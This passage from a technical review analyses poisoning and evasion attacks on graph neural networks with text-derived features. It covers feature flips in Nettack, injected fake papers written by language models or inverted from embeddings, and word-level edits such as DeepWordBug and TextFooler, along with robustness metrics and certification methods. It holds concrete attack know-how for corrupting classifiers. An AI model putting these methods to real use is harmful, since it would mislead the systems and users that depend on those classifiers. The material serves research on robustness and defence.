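Nettack can change features as well as edges. Zügner and colleagues assume binary features, with $X_{ui}=1$ if word $i$ occurs in the text of node $u$ and 0 otherwise. Flipping an entry from 0 to 1 adds a word to the text, and flipping it from 1 to 0 removes one. Cora's vocabulary has 1,433 words, so an attacker who may only alter the target paper has 1,433 flips to choose from. Words and edges share one budget:

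$$\sum_u\sum_i|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

Adding a word therefore costs as much as adding a citation.

The best word is easier to find than the best edge. Nettack's surrogate computes its scores as $\hat A^2XW$, which is linear in $X$. For a target $v_0$, a wrong class $c$ and the right class $c_{\text{old}}$, flipping $X_{ui}$ changes the wrong class's lead by exactly

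$$(1-2X_{ui})\,\big[\hat A^2\big]_{v_0u}\,\big(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\big).$$

The first factor is $+1$ when the attacker adds a word and $-1$ when the attacker removes one. The second is the weight of node $u$ for the target, and the third is how strongly word $i$ favours the wrong class. The gradient here gives the true effect of adding or removing a word, whereas gradients for edges can mislead an attacker.

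The formula also shows where a word does the most damage. Suppose every paper has three links and at most one path connects any two papers. The target's own words then have a weight of 1/4, those of a direct neighbour 1/8, and those of a paper two links away 1/16. An attacker who can't edit the target's text can still influence the target through its neighbours' texts, with at most half the effect.

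A false edge usually has a larger effect than a false word. In the same example, linking the target to a new paper gives every word of that paper a weight of 0.08. If four of those words each favour the wrong class as much as the single added word does, together they outweigh it (0.32 against 0.25). The new link also reduces the weight of the target's own words.

Nettack limits which words the attacker may add. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), Nettack first discards changes that violate the original graph's feature co-occurrence, the pattern of which words appear together. A word that never appears with a node's other words would reveal the change.

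### Why a changed vector is not yet a text

The co-occurrence test checks a list of words, but the attacker has to publish a text. Adding a word to an abstract takes only one more sentence. Removing a word can be awkward, because someone writing about neural networks would have trouble avoiding "neural" and would need a synonym from outside the vocabulary.

Turning poisoned features into text is much harder when the features come from a language model. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of continuous entries, none of which stands for a word. An attacker can calculate a vector that would mislead the GNN, but the encoder may not map any text to that vector.

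Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, studied injection attacks, in which the attacker adds new nodes to the graph instead of altering existing ones. On a citation network, that means uploading fake papers that cite real ones. Earlier injection attacks added feature vectors directly. They faced few constraints beyond limits on the number of new nodes and the links per node, and a requirement to keep every entry within the range of the original features. Lei, Hu and colleagues object that attackers upload papers, not vectors, and do not know which encoder the defender will use. A dense vector would also be easy to spot among sparse word counts.

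Their experiments are evasion tests on new nodes, so they do not measure poisoning. But a poisoner has to get from vector to text in the same way. They trained a three-layer GCN on 60% of the nodes, with features from GTR, an encoder that gives every text a vector of length one. Their first method calculates harmful vectors and then inverts them:

1. Optimise the injected vectors to mislead a surrogate, and after each update rescale them to length one, as GTR's own vectors are.
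2. Optionally, add a term to the objective that rewards similarity to the embeddings of real texts in the dataset. This term is the harmonious adversarial objective, or HAO.
3. Turn each vector into text with Vec2Text, a model that guesses a text from its embedding and corrects the guess over 20 rounds.

Vec2Text can recover 66% of texts that average 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only if the vector came from a real text. The embeddings of readable texts occupy a small part of the sphere formed by vectors of length one. When GTR encoded the texts that Vec2Text produced without HAO, their average cosine similarity to the intended vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed. HAO raised these figures to 0.67 and 0.59.

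In the second method, GPT-3.5 first writes the fake papers as readable text, and the attacker then optimises which real papers they link to. Lei, Hu and colleagues tried three kinds of content: text unlike that of the papers it will link to, text on unrelated subjects such as sport or history, and text that mixes several of the dataset's topics. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent when the same method, MetaGIA, places the links for both kinds of text.

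| Dataset | No attack | Best attack with injected vectors | Inverted text, with HAO | GPT-3.5 text unlike its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 80.8 |
| CiteSeer | 75.9 | 21.5 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| PubMed | 87.9 | 38.3 | 58.6 | 77.5 |

On Cora, injected vectors lowered the GCN's accuracy by 56 percentage points, inverted text by 21 and readable text by 6. With other prompts and ways of placing links, readable text did somewhat more damage on CiteSeer and PubMed, but the lowest accuracies were still 70.8% and 75.4%, respectively. The inverted texts were more harmful than the readable ones, but they were incoherent, so a human reader would notice them.

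HAO doesn't resolve the conflict, because bringing the vectors closer to real text makes them easier to invert but also less harmful. On PubMed, it increased the similarity between the inverted texts and the planned vectors nearly tenfold, yet the attack became weaker under three of the five ways of placing links. Without HAO, that similarity was only 0.06, but the attack still lowered accuracy to between 59% and 70%. The planned vectors can hardly explain that drop, so presumably the gibberish and the new links do harm on their own.

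Their third method, WTGIA, returns to word counts. The attacker chooses a binary vector, which is a list of words to include, and a language model writes a coherent text around that list. Far less is lost in turning this vector into text than in turning an embedding into text, because a writer can include a given word but cannot aim for a given value in one entry of an embedding. Words outside the victim model's vocabulary don't affect the vector, so the language model can use them freely to make the sentences read well. The drawback is that the attacker has designed the text for a victim model that counts words.

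### Attacks that edit real texts

Researchers in natural language processing had already found ways to fool a text classifier by editing its input, without calculating a target vector first. In most of these attacks, the attacker searches for the words that most influence the classifier, for instance by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the right class falls. The attacker then tries small edits to those words and keeps the most damaging ones. The methods differ mainly in the size of the edit.

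DeepWordBug produces typos by inserting, deleting, substituting or swapping letters, choosing the edits greedily. A reader will understand "reinforcemnet learning", but a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into known pieces, may break the misspelled word into fragments that mean little. A bag-of-words model with a fixed vocabulary drops the misspelled word, so a single typo works like flipping a feature from 1 to 0.

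BERT-Attack replaces whole words. The attacker gives the original text to BERT, an early language model, which suggests words that would fit in place of an important one. The attacker picks a suggestion that changes the classifier's prediction. The text given to BERT still includes the word being replaced, which keeps the suggestions closer to the original meaning. But a suggestion can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. For example, BERT might suggest "reduces" in place of "improves" in "the method improves accuracy". TextFooler also replaces individual words and is designed to preserve the meaning of the text.

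MAYA can paraphrase a whole sentence, rewrite a phrase within it or replace single words, and it repeatedly selects the paraphrase that most increases the classifier's error. Ma and colleagues use MAYA as their sentence-level attack, alongside DeepWordBug at the character level and BERT-Attack at the word level.

Lei and colleagues, in the 2025 benchmark that shares its first author with *Intruding with Words*, replace the whole text instead. They chose GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, to write the replacements. The attack proceeds as follows:

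1. Choose nodes at random, favouring those with few links.
2. For each one, collect its text, its class and the classes of its neighbours.
3. Rule out the node's own class and all of its neighbours' classes. If no class is left, fall back on the one that is rarest among the neighbours.
4. Have the language model write a fluent text of similar length that belongs to one of the remaining classes.
5. Check the length and the apparent class, then encode the new text as the node's features.

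A paper on neural networks whose neighbours are about learning theory might be given an abstract on genetic algorithms, which contradicts both the node's label and its neighbours' topics. The attacker needs labels, but no surrogate model or gradients. An attacker who knows the classes of only 10% of the nodes would have to guess most of the neighbours' classes.

Replacing a node's whole text is not meant to preserve its meaning. The new text can look normal by itself, but anyone who knows the paper or product that the node represents will see that the text describes something else. Lei and colleagues also use a large attack budget. They replace the texts of 80% of the training nodes for poisoning and 40% of the test nodes for evasion.

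### From fooling a text model to poisoning a GNN

Ma and colleagues turn three evasion attacks, DeepWordBug, BERT-Attack and MAYA, into poisoning attacks. They first edit the texts of the training nodes to fool a fixed text model. The victim's feature enhancer then encodes the edited texts, and a GNN trains on the resulting features with clean edges.

Ma and colleagues do not attack the language model's weights because they think poisoning a model with so many parameters would take too many resources. Assuming unpoisoned weights is realistic for an embedding model that the victim downloads or rents, but less so for enhancers such as TAPE and SimTeG, which train a language model on the dataset's own labels. A victim who collected the data after the attack and then fine-tuned on it would train the language model on edited texts too.

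This recipe solves a different problem from the one a poisoner has. For each training node $i$ separately, the text attack looks for

$$\max_{s_i'}\ \mathcal L\big(g(s_i'),y_i\big)\quad\text{with } s_i' \text{ close in meaning to } s_i,$$

where $g$ is the fixed text model and $y_i$ the right class. A poisoner wants texts that do harm after the GNN has learned from them:

$$\max_{\{s_i'\}}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A,E(s'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A,E(s'))\big).$$

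Here $E$ is the encoder and $f_\theta$ is the GNN. The second problem has the same two levels as structural poisoning, and the recipe skips the inner level, as Nettack does. But Nettack's false edges still affect the target at prediction time, whereas edits to training texts leave a test node's own text unchanged.

Another reason to expect little from this shortcut is that an edit that preserves a text's meaning leaves the node's label correct. The GNN then trains on difficult inputs with the right answers, which is close to adversarial training, a standard way to make models more robust. Ma and colleagues found that some GNNs became slightly more accurate after text poisoning, and they suggest that the edits may have acted as data augmentation. When GPT-4o-mini changes a text so that it fits another class, the old label no longer matches the text. The node then affects training much like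 a mislabelled example, although its edges still point to its original class.

### What if the attacker does not know the encoder?

In the gray-box setting, the attacker does not know how the victim encodes the texts. Lei and colleagues tested how much this matters for TextFooler. They tuned the attack against a GCN with features from MiniLM, a small language model, then gave the edited texts to GCNs with features from MiniLM, bag-of-words or RoBERTa, another small language model. This was an evasion test in the inductive setting, with a perturbation rate of 0.4. Each cell of the table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent, first on clean data and then under attack.

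| Dataset | MiniLM (as in the attack) | Bag-of-words | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.35 → 57.32 | 85.98 → 85.30 | 87.76 → 87.39 |
| CiteSeer | 75.76 → 50.78 | 73.93 → 72.99 | 75.60 → 75.18 |
| PubMed | 89.28 → 63.32 | 86.84 → 86.13 | 88.76 → 86.35 |
| WikiCS | 83.81 → 74.26 | 81.92 → 81.52 | 84.86 → 84.39 |
| Instagram | 65.06 → 52.85 | 63.05 → 63.11 | 66.75 → 66.06 |
| Reddit | 66.98 → 53.80 | 60.22 → 60.54 | 67.76 → 66.41 |
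| History | 84.57 → 84.47 | 81.97 → 81.79 | 85.00 → 85.01 |

On Cora, the GCN lost 29 points under the attack when the victim used MiniLM, but less than one point with either of the other encoders. If the rate of 0.4 means that 40% of the test texts were edited, as in Lei and colleagues' attack with GPT-4o-mini, most of the edited papers must have changed class. Across all seven datasets, the largest loss with a different encoder was 2.4 points, for RoBERTa on PubMed. On History, a network of books, the attack failed even with the matching encoder. The WikiCS figure for MiniLM is unreliable because its standard deviation over three runs was 13.5 points.

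The likely reason is that TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms. A good encoder should give near-synonyms nearly the same vector, so the attack has to find the few substitutions that MiniLM handles badly, and RoBERTa handles different ones badly. Bag-of-words treats every synonym as a new word, but TextFooler changes only a handful of the words in an abstract, and they are not selected for their effect on word counts.

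The text edits that barely affected the GCN did more damage to GNNGuard, a network designed to resist structural attacks, which ignores links between nodes with dissimilar features. With RoBERTa features, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 71.4% on Cora and from 90.2% to 82.3% on PubMed. This is possibly because an edited text needs to become only slightly less similar to its neighbours' texts for GNNGuard to cut the links, and the node must then be classified almost entirely from its edited text.

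WTGIA, which targets bag-of-words features, also transfers poorly to other encoders, at least on Cora. Lei and colleagues injected 60 fake papers with about 17 links each. A GCN's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 59.3% with bag-of-words features, but only from 87.8% to 85.4% with RoBERTa features. They conclude that the attack overfits to the encoder, but their PubMed results support this less well. There, with twice the budget, the GCN lost 11.1 points with bag-of-words and 9.7 with either language model, and a GAT lost more with MiniLM (24.3) than with bag-of-words (20.1). The fake papers also add thousands of links, which can reduce accuracy whatever the encoder.

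Attacks that change only edges depend less on the encoder than attacks on text do. When Lei and colleagues used PGD to choose edge changes against a GCN with bag-of-words features, such a GCN lost 20 points on Cora, and one with RoBERTa features still lost 14. Every victim model receives the same false edges, but the features computed from an edited sentence depend on the encoder.

For TextFooler, then, the attacker has to guess the exact encoder. Knowing that the victim uses a small language model is not enough, since MiniLM and RoBERTa are both small language models. Nobody seems to have run the same transfer test for poisoning, but there is little reason to expect a better result. If the edits hardly move a text's vector in the victim's encoder, the GNN trains on almost the same features as before. Ma and colleagues do not name the text model on which they tuned their text attacks, so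 small losses may mean that the victims' encoders are robust, or just that the attacks were tuned on a different model.

Lei and colleagues therefore leave TextFooler out of their main experiments and replace whole texts instead, which they report generally lowers accuracy with every encoder. An abstract about genetic algorithms looks like one to any competent encoder, but also to a human reader, which is a serious drawback for an attacker such as the seller. A description that places a restricted product in a harmless category regardless of the encoder would also mislead its intended customers.

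## How is robustness measured across attack budgets?

To measure the damage from poisoning, researchers train the same model once on clean data and once on poisoned data, then compare the two versions on the same test nodes. Accuracy under attack is the percentage of those nodes that the poisoned version classifies correctly. The relative drop in accuracy (RDA) is the share of the clean accuracy that the attack removes:

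$$\mathrm{RDA}=\frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{attack}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A robust model has high accuracy under attack and a low RDA, but the model with the highest accuracy under attack may not have the lowest RDA. The table shows some of Ma and colleagues' results for a GCN on Cora, in percent.

| Attack | Features | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | RDA |
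|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, 5 edges per target | Shallow | 85.46 | 58.15 | 31.96 |
| | text-embedding-3-large | 89.64 | 61.05 | 31.89 |
| | TAPE | 83.11 | 65.41 | 21.30 |
| Metattack, 20% of edges | Shallow | 81.02 | 74.60 | 7.92 |
| | KEA | 84.20 | 77.02 | 8.53 |
| | ModernBert | 77.71 | 72.39 | 6.85 |

Under Nettack, the GCN with text-embedding-3-large is about three points more accurate than the one with shallow embeddings, yet their RDAs are almost identical. Rearranging the formula shows why:

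$$\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{attack}}=\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{clean}}\times(1-\mathrm{RDA}).$$

Text-embedding-3-large has 1.050 times the accuracy of shallow embeddings under attack, but it already had 1.049 times their accuracy on the clean graph, so nearly all of its lead comes from better classification rather than lower sensitivity to the attack. TAPE is two points less accurate than shallow embeddings on the clean graph but seven points more accurate under attack, so it does lose less accuracy to the attack.

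In the Metattack rows, KEA has higher accuracy than shallow embeddings but also a higher RDA, while ModernBert is lower on both. A shopping site choosing a classifier would care about accuracy under attack, since that determines how many products are misclassified. Judging whether a type of feature resists poisoning also requires the RDA.

RDA can mislead when used alone. A model that ignores its inputs and puts every paper in the largest class has an RDA of zero, because no change to the graph affects it. RDA also understates the harm to accurate models. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% and a fall from 60% to 58.8% both give an RDA of 2%, but the first doubles the number of errors and the second raises it by only 3%.

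Lei and colleagues rank the models on each dataset, by accuracy under attack or by relative drop in accuracy, and then average each model's ranks. This keeps one dataset with large losses from dominating, but it hides whether first and second place differ by ten points or a tenth of a point. It can also favour models that fail to run on some datasets. In their example, a model with ranks 1, 2 and 3 averages 2, while a model with ranks 1 and 2 that could not run on the third dataset averages 1.5.

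### What does a budget of 5 edges or 20% mean?

Researchers state attack budgets as edge changes per target, a share of all edges, or a share of the training texts. The table converts the budgets in the two main poisoning studies into counts on Cora, which has 5,429 edges and 2,708 papers. Using 10% of the papers for training gives 271 training texts.

| Attack | Stated budget | Changes on Cora |
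|---|---|---|
| Nettack, SGA, NAG-R | 1 or 5 edges per target | 1 or 5 for each target |
| Metattack, PGA | 5% or 20% of edges | 271 or 1,086 |
| DICE | 10% or 40% of edges | 543 or 2,172 |
| HeuristicAttack | 30% of edges | 1,629 |
| Replacement texts from GPT-4o-mini | 80% of training texts | 217 |

Ma and colleagues gave DICE twice the budget of the other non-targeted attacks because it usually does little damage. They tested each text attack at a single strength rather than at low and high levels. The table also doesn't show whether 217 rewritten abstracts are comparable to 1,086 false citations.

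Five false edges have less effect on a target that has many true ones. Ma and colleagues attack only test nodes with more than ten edges, whereas the average paper in Cora has four. In the earlier toy example, where a node's feature is $+1$ or $-1$ by class, five cross-class edges lower the neighbourhood mean from 1 to 0.41 for a node with eleven true edges, and from 1 to zero for a node with four. Nettack with five edges is therefore a fairly mild test on well-connected nodes. Zügner and colleagues avoided this problem by setting Nettack's budget to the target's edge count plus two, which would allow thirteen changes for a node with eleven edges.

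The choice of targets also explains why shallow embeddings have two clean accuracies in the first table. Their accuracy is 85.46% on the target nodes and 81.02% on the whole test set, so the losses from Nettack and Metattack are not directly comparable.

**Share of all edges.** A budget of 20% sounds as if a fifth of each paper's links were false. But Li and colleagues found that Metattack mostly changes edges that involve training nodes, so the damage there is much denser. Suppose that a share $t$ of the nodes is in training, that the budget is a share $b$ of all edges, and that each change touches exactly one training node. With $N$ nodes and $E$ edges, each training node receives $bE/(tN)$ changes on average, while the average node has $2E/N$ true links. The ratio of changes to true links at training nodes is then

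$$\frac{bE/(tN)}{2E/N}=\frac{b}{2t}.$$

With $b=0.2$ and $t=0.1$, the ratio is 1. The attacker can make four changes around every training paper in Cora, as many as the paper has true links. At a budget of 5% the ratio is 0.25, and at the 30% that Lei and colleagues use it is 1.5. For a given budget, the ratio depends on the share of labelled nodes but not on the size of the graph. With Kipf and Welling's 140 labelled papers, a 20% budget would allow nearly two changes for every true link at a training node. The same 20% budget can therefore be about twice as severe in one study as in another.

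A percentage also doesn't show how much work the attack would take. Twenty percent of the edges is 1,086 changes on Cora but about 43,000 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles with only four times as many nodes. For the seller with a few extra accounts, the number of changes matters more than the percentage.

### What a curve shows that a single budget does not

A robustness curve plots accuracy against the attack budget, starting from the clean accuracy at a budget of zero. Lei and colleagues report enough results to draw a rough curve for WTGIA, which adds fake papers written around a chosen list of words. WTGIA is an evasion attack, but a curve for poisoning would be read the same way. The table gives percent accuracy on Cora with bag-of-words features. The attacker adds links equal to 20% or 40% of the original number.

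| Model | No attack | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.0 | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| RobustGCN | 86.2 | 78.9 | 75.0 |
| SoftMedianGDC | 80.6 | 80.9 | 79.0 |

RobustGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and uses their variance to weight each node's neighbours. SoftMedianGDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median, which a few unusual neighbours cannot shift much. SoftMedianGDC is clearly the best of the three at a budget of 40%, but the worst by more than five points when there is no attack. Its curve crosses RobustGCN's somewhere below 20%, so the better choice between them depends on how large an attack the defender expects, and testing only at 40% would miss this.

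The GCN's curve is also far from straight. It loses 27 points over the first 20% and 11 over the next 20%, so doubling the loss at 20% would overestimate the loss at 40%.

Curves also help separate sensitivity from clean accuracy. If two models have the same RDA at every budget, the gap between their accuracies shrinks as the budget grows, because both accuracies are multiplied by the same falling factor. A widening gap must therefore come from a difference in sensitivity. Ma and colleagues report a widening gap between language-model features and shallow embeddings under targeted attacks, but they tabulate only the higher budgets and show the lower ones as box plots that pool several attacks, so readers cannot check the pattern for a particular model and dataset.

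### Weak attacks and unequal starting points

If an attack barely works, ranking models by accuracy under attack mostly reproduces the ranking by clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues give this as their reason for using large budgets and leaving out some popular attacks. When Ma and colleagues tested nine kinds of features with a GCN on Cora, the ranking under DeepWordBug, an attack that adds typos, matched the clean ranking except that two pairs of adjacent models swapped places. A high rank under DeepWordBug is therefore no evidence that a model resists the attack.

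An attack can be strong on one dataset and useless on another. With shallow embeddings and a budget of 20%, PGA lowers a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.9%, while Metattack lowers it to 74.6%. On PubMed, PGA leaves the GCN at its clean accuracy of 86.2%, while Metattack lowers it to 74.1%. A sensible summary would be the lowest accuracy under any of several attacks at the same budget, since a real attacker would choose the attack that works. An average over attacks makes a model look more robust when weak attacks are added to the test.

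Unequal clean accuracy distorts the comparison even when the attack is strong. Under Metattack on ogbn-products, Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.3% for the best GCN with language-model features and 63.8% for the GCN with shallow embeddings, a relative difference of 32.1%. On the clean graph, the best such GCN was already 30.2% more accurate in relative terms, so the attack accounts for very little of the difference.

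Lei and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing only models with similar clean accuracy, and they criticise earlier benchmarks for including models that do much worse than the others before any attack. That rule is hard to follow when evaluating language-model features, because higher clean accuracy is the main reason for using them. Reporting clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and RDA together is a reasonable alternative.

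### What difference does validation data make?

Most researchers set aside some labelled nodes as a validation set to choose a model's settings or decide when to stop training. Using a validation set can weaken a poisoning attack considerably. Lei and colleagues compared Metattack with HeuristicAttack, the random attack that favours edges at training nodes, against victim models trained with and without a validation set. The table gives mean accuracies in percent over three runs, with standard deviations.

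| Dataset | Clean | Attack | Without validation | With validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.91 ± 0.83 | HeuristicAttack | 61.30 ± 1.00 | 70.33 ± 2.89 |
| | | Metattack | 75.13 ± 1.28 | 77.86 ± 0.08 |
| CiteSeer | 71.65 ± 0.61 | HeuristicAttack | 65.90 ± 1.18 | 70.64 ± 1.11 |
| | | Metattack | 62.00 ± 0.69 | 68.82 ± 0.15 |

Lei and colleagues do not describe the validation procedure or state the budget for this comparison. Poisoned training edges probably cause the network to learn a rule that fits the training nodes but fails elsewhere. Validation nodes have clean labels and, because both attacks concentrate on training nodes, fewer false edges. Validation accuracy is then a good guide to test accuracy, and the victim can keep a version of the model from before it learned the bad rule. An attacker who expected this could use part of the budget to attack the validation nodes.

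Lei and colleagues use the comparison to justify choosing HeuristicAttack for their main experiments. They argue that Metattack does little damage to victims with validation and cannot handle large graphs. The point about large graphs is sound, but the table supports the claim about damage only on Cora, where HeuristicAttack does more damage than Metattack in both conditions. On CiteSeer, Metattack does more damage in both.

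Validation undoes a larger share of the damage from HeuristicAttack than from Metattack: 42% versus 35% on Cora, and 82% versus 71% on CiteSeer. With validation, HeuristicAttack lowers a GCN's accuracy on CiteSeer by only one point, which is within the variation between runs. If the attack is as weak there in the main experiments, the CiteSeer ranking has the flaw that Lei and colleagues warn about.

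### Matching the attack to the learning setting

The timing of an attack has to fit the way the model learns, a point Lei and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues on adversarial training for GNNs. In the transductive setting, a model that has trained on the clean graph can repeat its stored predictions after an evasion attack. A model that does this has an RDA of exactly zero at every budget, and its robustness curve is a horizontal line at the clean accuracy. In their comparison of benchmarks, Lei and colleagues list two earlier ones that combine evasion attacks with transductive learning: a 2024 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, and TrustGLM, a 2025 benchmark of GraphLLMs.

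Stored predictions do not help against poisoning, because the defender never sees the clean graph. Ma and colleagues poison the graph before training, so their structural results do not have this flaw.

### Can an attack make a model better?

Sometimes a model is more accurate when trained on poisoned data than on clean data, which makes the RDA negative. The largest such gain in Ma and colleagues' results is for GraphSAGE with ModernBert features on Cora. Under DeepWordBug, its accuracy rises from 74.78% to 77.35%, an RDA of $-3.44\%$.

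Ma and colleagues suggest that edited texts act as data augmentation and that false edges act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They add that the baseline cannot benefit from false edges because it relies mainly on the graph. But in their results for PGA on PubMed, the baseline has a negative RDA with all three GNNs ($-0.01\%$, $-0.71\%$ and $-0.39\%$).

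Noise is a simpler explanation for most of these cases. Ma and colleagues average five runs with different random seeds and do not report standard deviations. Lei and colleagues found standard deviations of around one point for a GCN on Cora. If the runs of Ma and colleagues vary as much and are independent, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx0.63\ \text{points}.$$

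Chance alone would then often produce differences of up to about 1.3 points, or an RDA of about 1.6% in either direction for a model with 80% accuracy. Ma and colleagues report 108 RDAs for DeepWordBug, one for each combination of features, GNN and dataset. Of these, 39 are negative, and all but five lie within 1.2% of zero. If the attack did nothing, about half would be negative, so these results fit a small amount of noise around an effect close to zero.

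The five larger values all involve SimTeG or ModernBert, and at least one of them is hard to attribute to the attack. SimTeG with GAT has a clean accuracy of 93.06% on PubMed and loses about 5% under each text attack, falling to 88.32% under DeepWordBug, 88.05% under BERT-Attack and 88.41% under MAYA. DeepWordBug hardly affects the other features on PubMed, apart from ModernBert. MAYA is usually the most harmful of the three attacks, but here it does the least damage. PGA, which changes only edges and is otherwise nearly harmless on PubMed, also lowers the accuracy of SimTeG with GAT to 87.78%.

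Four very different attacks are unlikely to do the same amount of harm. More likely, the clean result is unusually high, through chance or a mistake, and the model's normal accuracy is about 88%. ModernBert with GAT shows a similar pattern on PubMed, losing 8% to 11% under the text attacks and 6% under PGA.

A wrong clean result affects every RDA calculated from it. Under Metattack, SimTeG with GAT has an RDA of 19.6% on PubMed, worse than the 15.5% for shallow embeddings. If the clean accuracy were 88.3%, the RDA would be about 15.2%, and SimTeG would be level with shallow embeddings. SimTeG's clean result on PubMed with a GCN may instead be too low, since it seems to gain about 1.9% from each of the three text attacks. SimTeG fine-tunes a language model, so its features may differ between training runs. Repeating only the GNN training with new seeds would not average out that variation.

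### What does certified robustness certify?

An attack can show that a model is fragile but not that it is robust, since somebody may find a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction. Ma and colleagues used randomised smoothing, a method that certifies predictions by repeating them on many randomly altered copies of the input. They started from models that had trained on graphs poisoned by Metattack at the 20% budget, and proceeded as follows:

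1. Make a copy of the graph in which each edge disappears with probability 0.4. Add no edges.
2. Let the trained model classify the node in this copy.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and use the results to calculate a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the probability $p$ that the model gives its most common answer.
4. Work out how many edges an attacker could delete before another answer might become more common.

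The last step needs only elementary probability. Suppose an attacker deletes $r$ particular edges. In the random copies of the original graph, all $r$ of these edges are missing with probability $0.4^r$. Those copies have the same distribution as the random copies of the attacked graph. The most common answer fails to appear in at most a share $1-p$ of all the original copies. Even if every one of those failures fell among the copies that lack the $r$ edges, the share of failures there would be at most $(1-p)/0.4^r$. The answer keeps its majority if that share is below one half, so the certificate holds when

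$$p>1-\tfrac12\,(0.4)^r.$$

The model must give the same answer in more than 80% of the copies for one deletion, 92% for two, and 96.8% for three.

Certified accuracy is the percentage of nodes that the smoothed model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for at least one deletion. The mean certified radius is the average number of deletions the certificates cover. Each table cell gives the certified accuracy, then the mean certified radius.

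| Dataset | Shallow | text-embedding-3-large | E5-Large | TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 51.36 / 1.74 | 60.08 / 2.05 | 63.54 / 2.36 | 64.47 / 2.33 |
| PubMed | 34.23 / 0.97 | 41.74 / 1.07 | 68.16 / 2.17 | 68.87 / 1.90 |
| ogbn-products | 34.23 / 0.86 | 65.39 / 1.97 | 70.31 / 2.09 | 73.44 / 2.01 |
| tape-arxiv23 | 28.23 / 0.93 | 34.36 / 1.01 | 46.47 / 1.22 | 54.24 / 1.08 |

The language-model features do better everywhere, although text-embedding-3-large has only a small advantage in radius on PubMed and tape-arxiv23. Shallow embeddings have the same figure, 34.23%, on both PubMed and ogbn-products, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

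These certificates apply to a second attack, made at prediction time, after the model's weights are fixed. They do not bound the damage from training on another poisoned graph. They also cover only deletions, although about 81% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were additions. With these settings, smoothing cannot certify against even one added edge. An added edge would survive in 60% of the random copies but never appears in copies of the original graph, so the earlier results do not cover the model's answers in that majority of cases.

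A certificate against edge deletions largely measures how little a model depends on its edges. A network that ignored edges would give the same answer in every copy and receive the largest possible radius. The results therefore fit the earlier finding that GNNs with rich features depend less on the graph, but they are not evidence that such GNNs resist poisoning.

### Certificates against poisoning itself

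Certifying a model against poisoning requires a proof that covers every model that could result from training on altered data. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) does this for GNNs with a method called QPCert. The attacker can move the feature vectors of some nodes by at most a distance $\delta$ each, but cannot change labels or edges.

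The main difficulty is the two-level problem from structural poisoning, in which the attacker's choice changes the outcome of training. QPCert turns it into a problem with one level:

1. Replace the GNN with a simpler model that makes the same predictions. When a network is extremely wide and trains with a particular loss, it is equivalent to a support vector machine, a classifier that compares a new example with the training examples. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the score of test node $t$ is $\sum_i y_i\alpha_iQ_{ti}$. Here $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a weight that training sets, and $Q_{ti}$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the output for node $t$.
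2. Calculate how far each entry of $Q$ can move when the attacker changes the features within the budget.
3. Replace the training process with the equations that its solution must satisfy. The attacker's problem then no longer contains a separate training problem.
4. Rewrite these equations as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with two yes-or-no variables for each labelled node.
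5. Search for the poisoning that moves the score furthest towards the other class. If the score keeps its sign even then, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction.

The second step lets the entries of $Q$ vary more freely than real feature changes allow. A positive result is still a proof, but a negative one may only mean that the bounds were too loose. The proof is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for finite ones that are wide enough. The program grows with the number of labelled nodes, so it best suits graphs with few labels.

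QPCert could in principle cover some text poisoning, if the encoder is fixed and the edited texts' vectors stay within $\delta$ of the original vectors. Adding a typo or swapping in a synonym might meet that condition, but rewriting an abstract to fit another class probably would not, unless $\delta$ were so large that few predictions could be certified.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extends the approach to attackers who change training labels. Its certificates are exact for sufficiently wide networks, so a failed test means a harmful set of label changes exists. It cites an experiment in which changing a single label lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a reduced version of Cora-ML. This is relevant to text poisoning because an abstract rewritten to fit another class acts much like a wrong label.

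Neither certificate covers false edges between existing nodes. A model's measured robustness to Metattack or DICE is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case robustness, because a stronger attack could do more damage.

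## Do language-model features withstand poisoned edges better?

Ma and colleagues ran the largest test of this question. They compared their 24 victim models, each combining one of eight feature enhancers with one of three GNNs, to the same GNNs trained on shallow embeddings. On poisoned graphs, the models with language-model features were nearly always more accurate. They also usually lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy, but this second advantage has many exceptions, and its size depends heavily on the attack, the dataset and the GNN.

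### The experiments

Ma and colleagues poisoned four graphs: Cora, PubMed, a sample of 12,011 products from ogbn-products and a sample of 13,167 papers from tape-arxiv23. They used three attacks on single nodes (Nettack, SGA and NAG-R) and three on the whole test set (Metattack, DICE and PGA), each at a low and a high budget. They did not change the texts. Each victim model had 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for validation.

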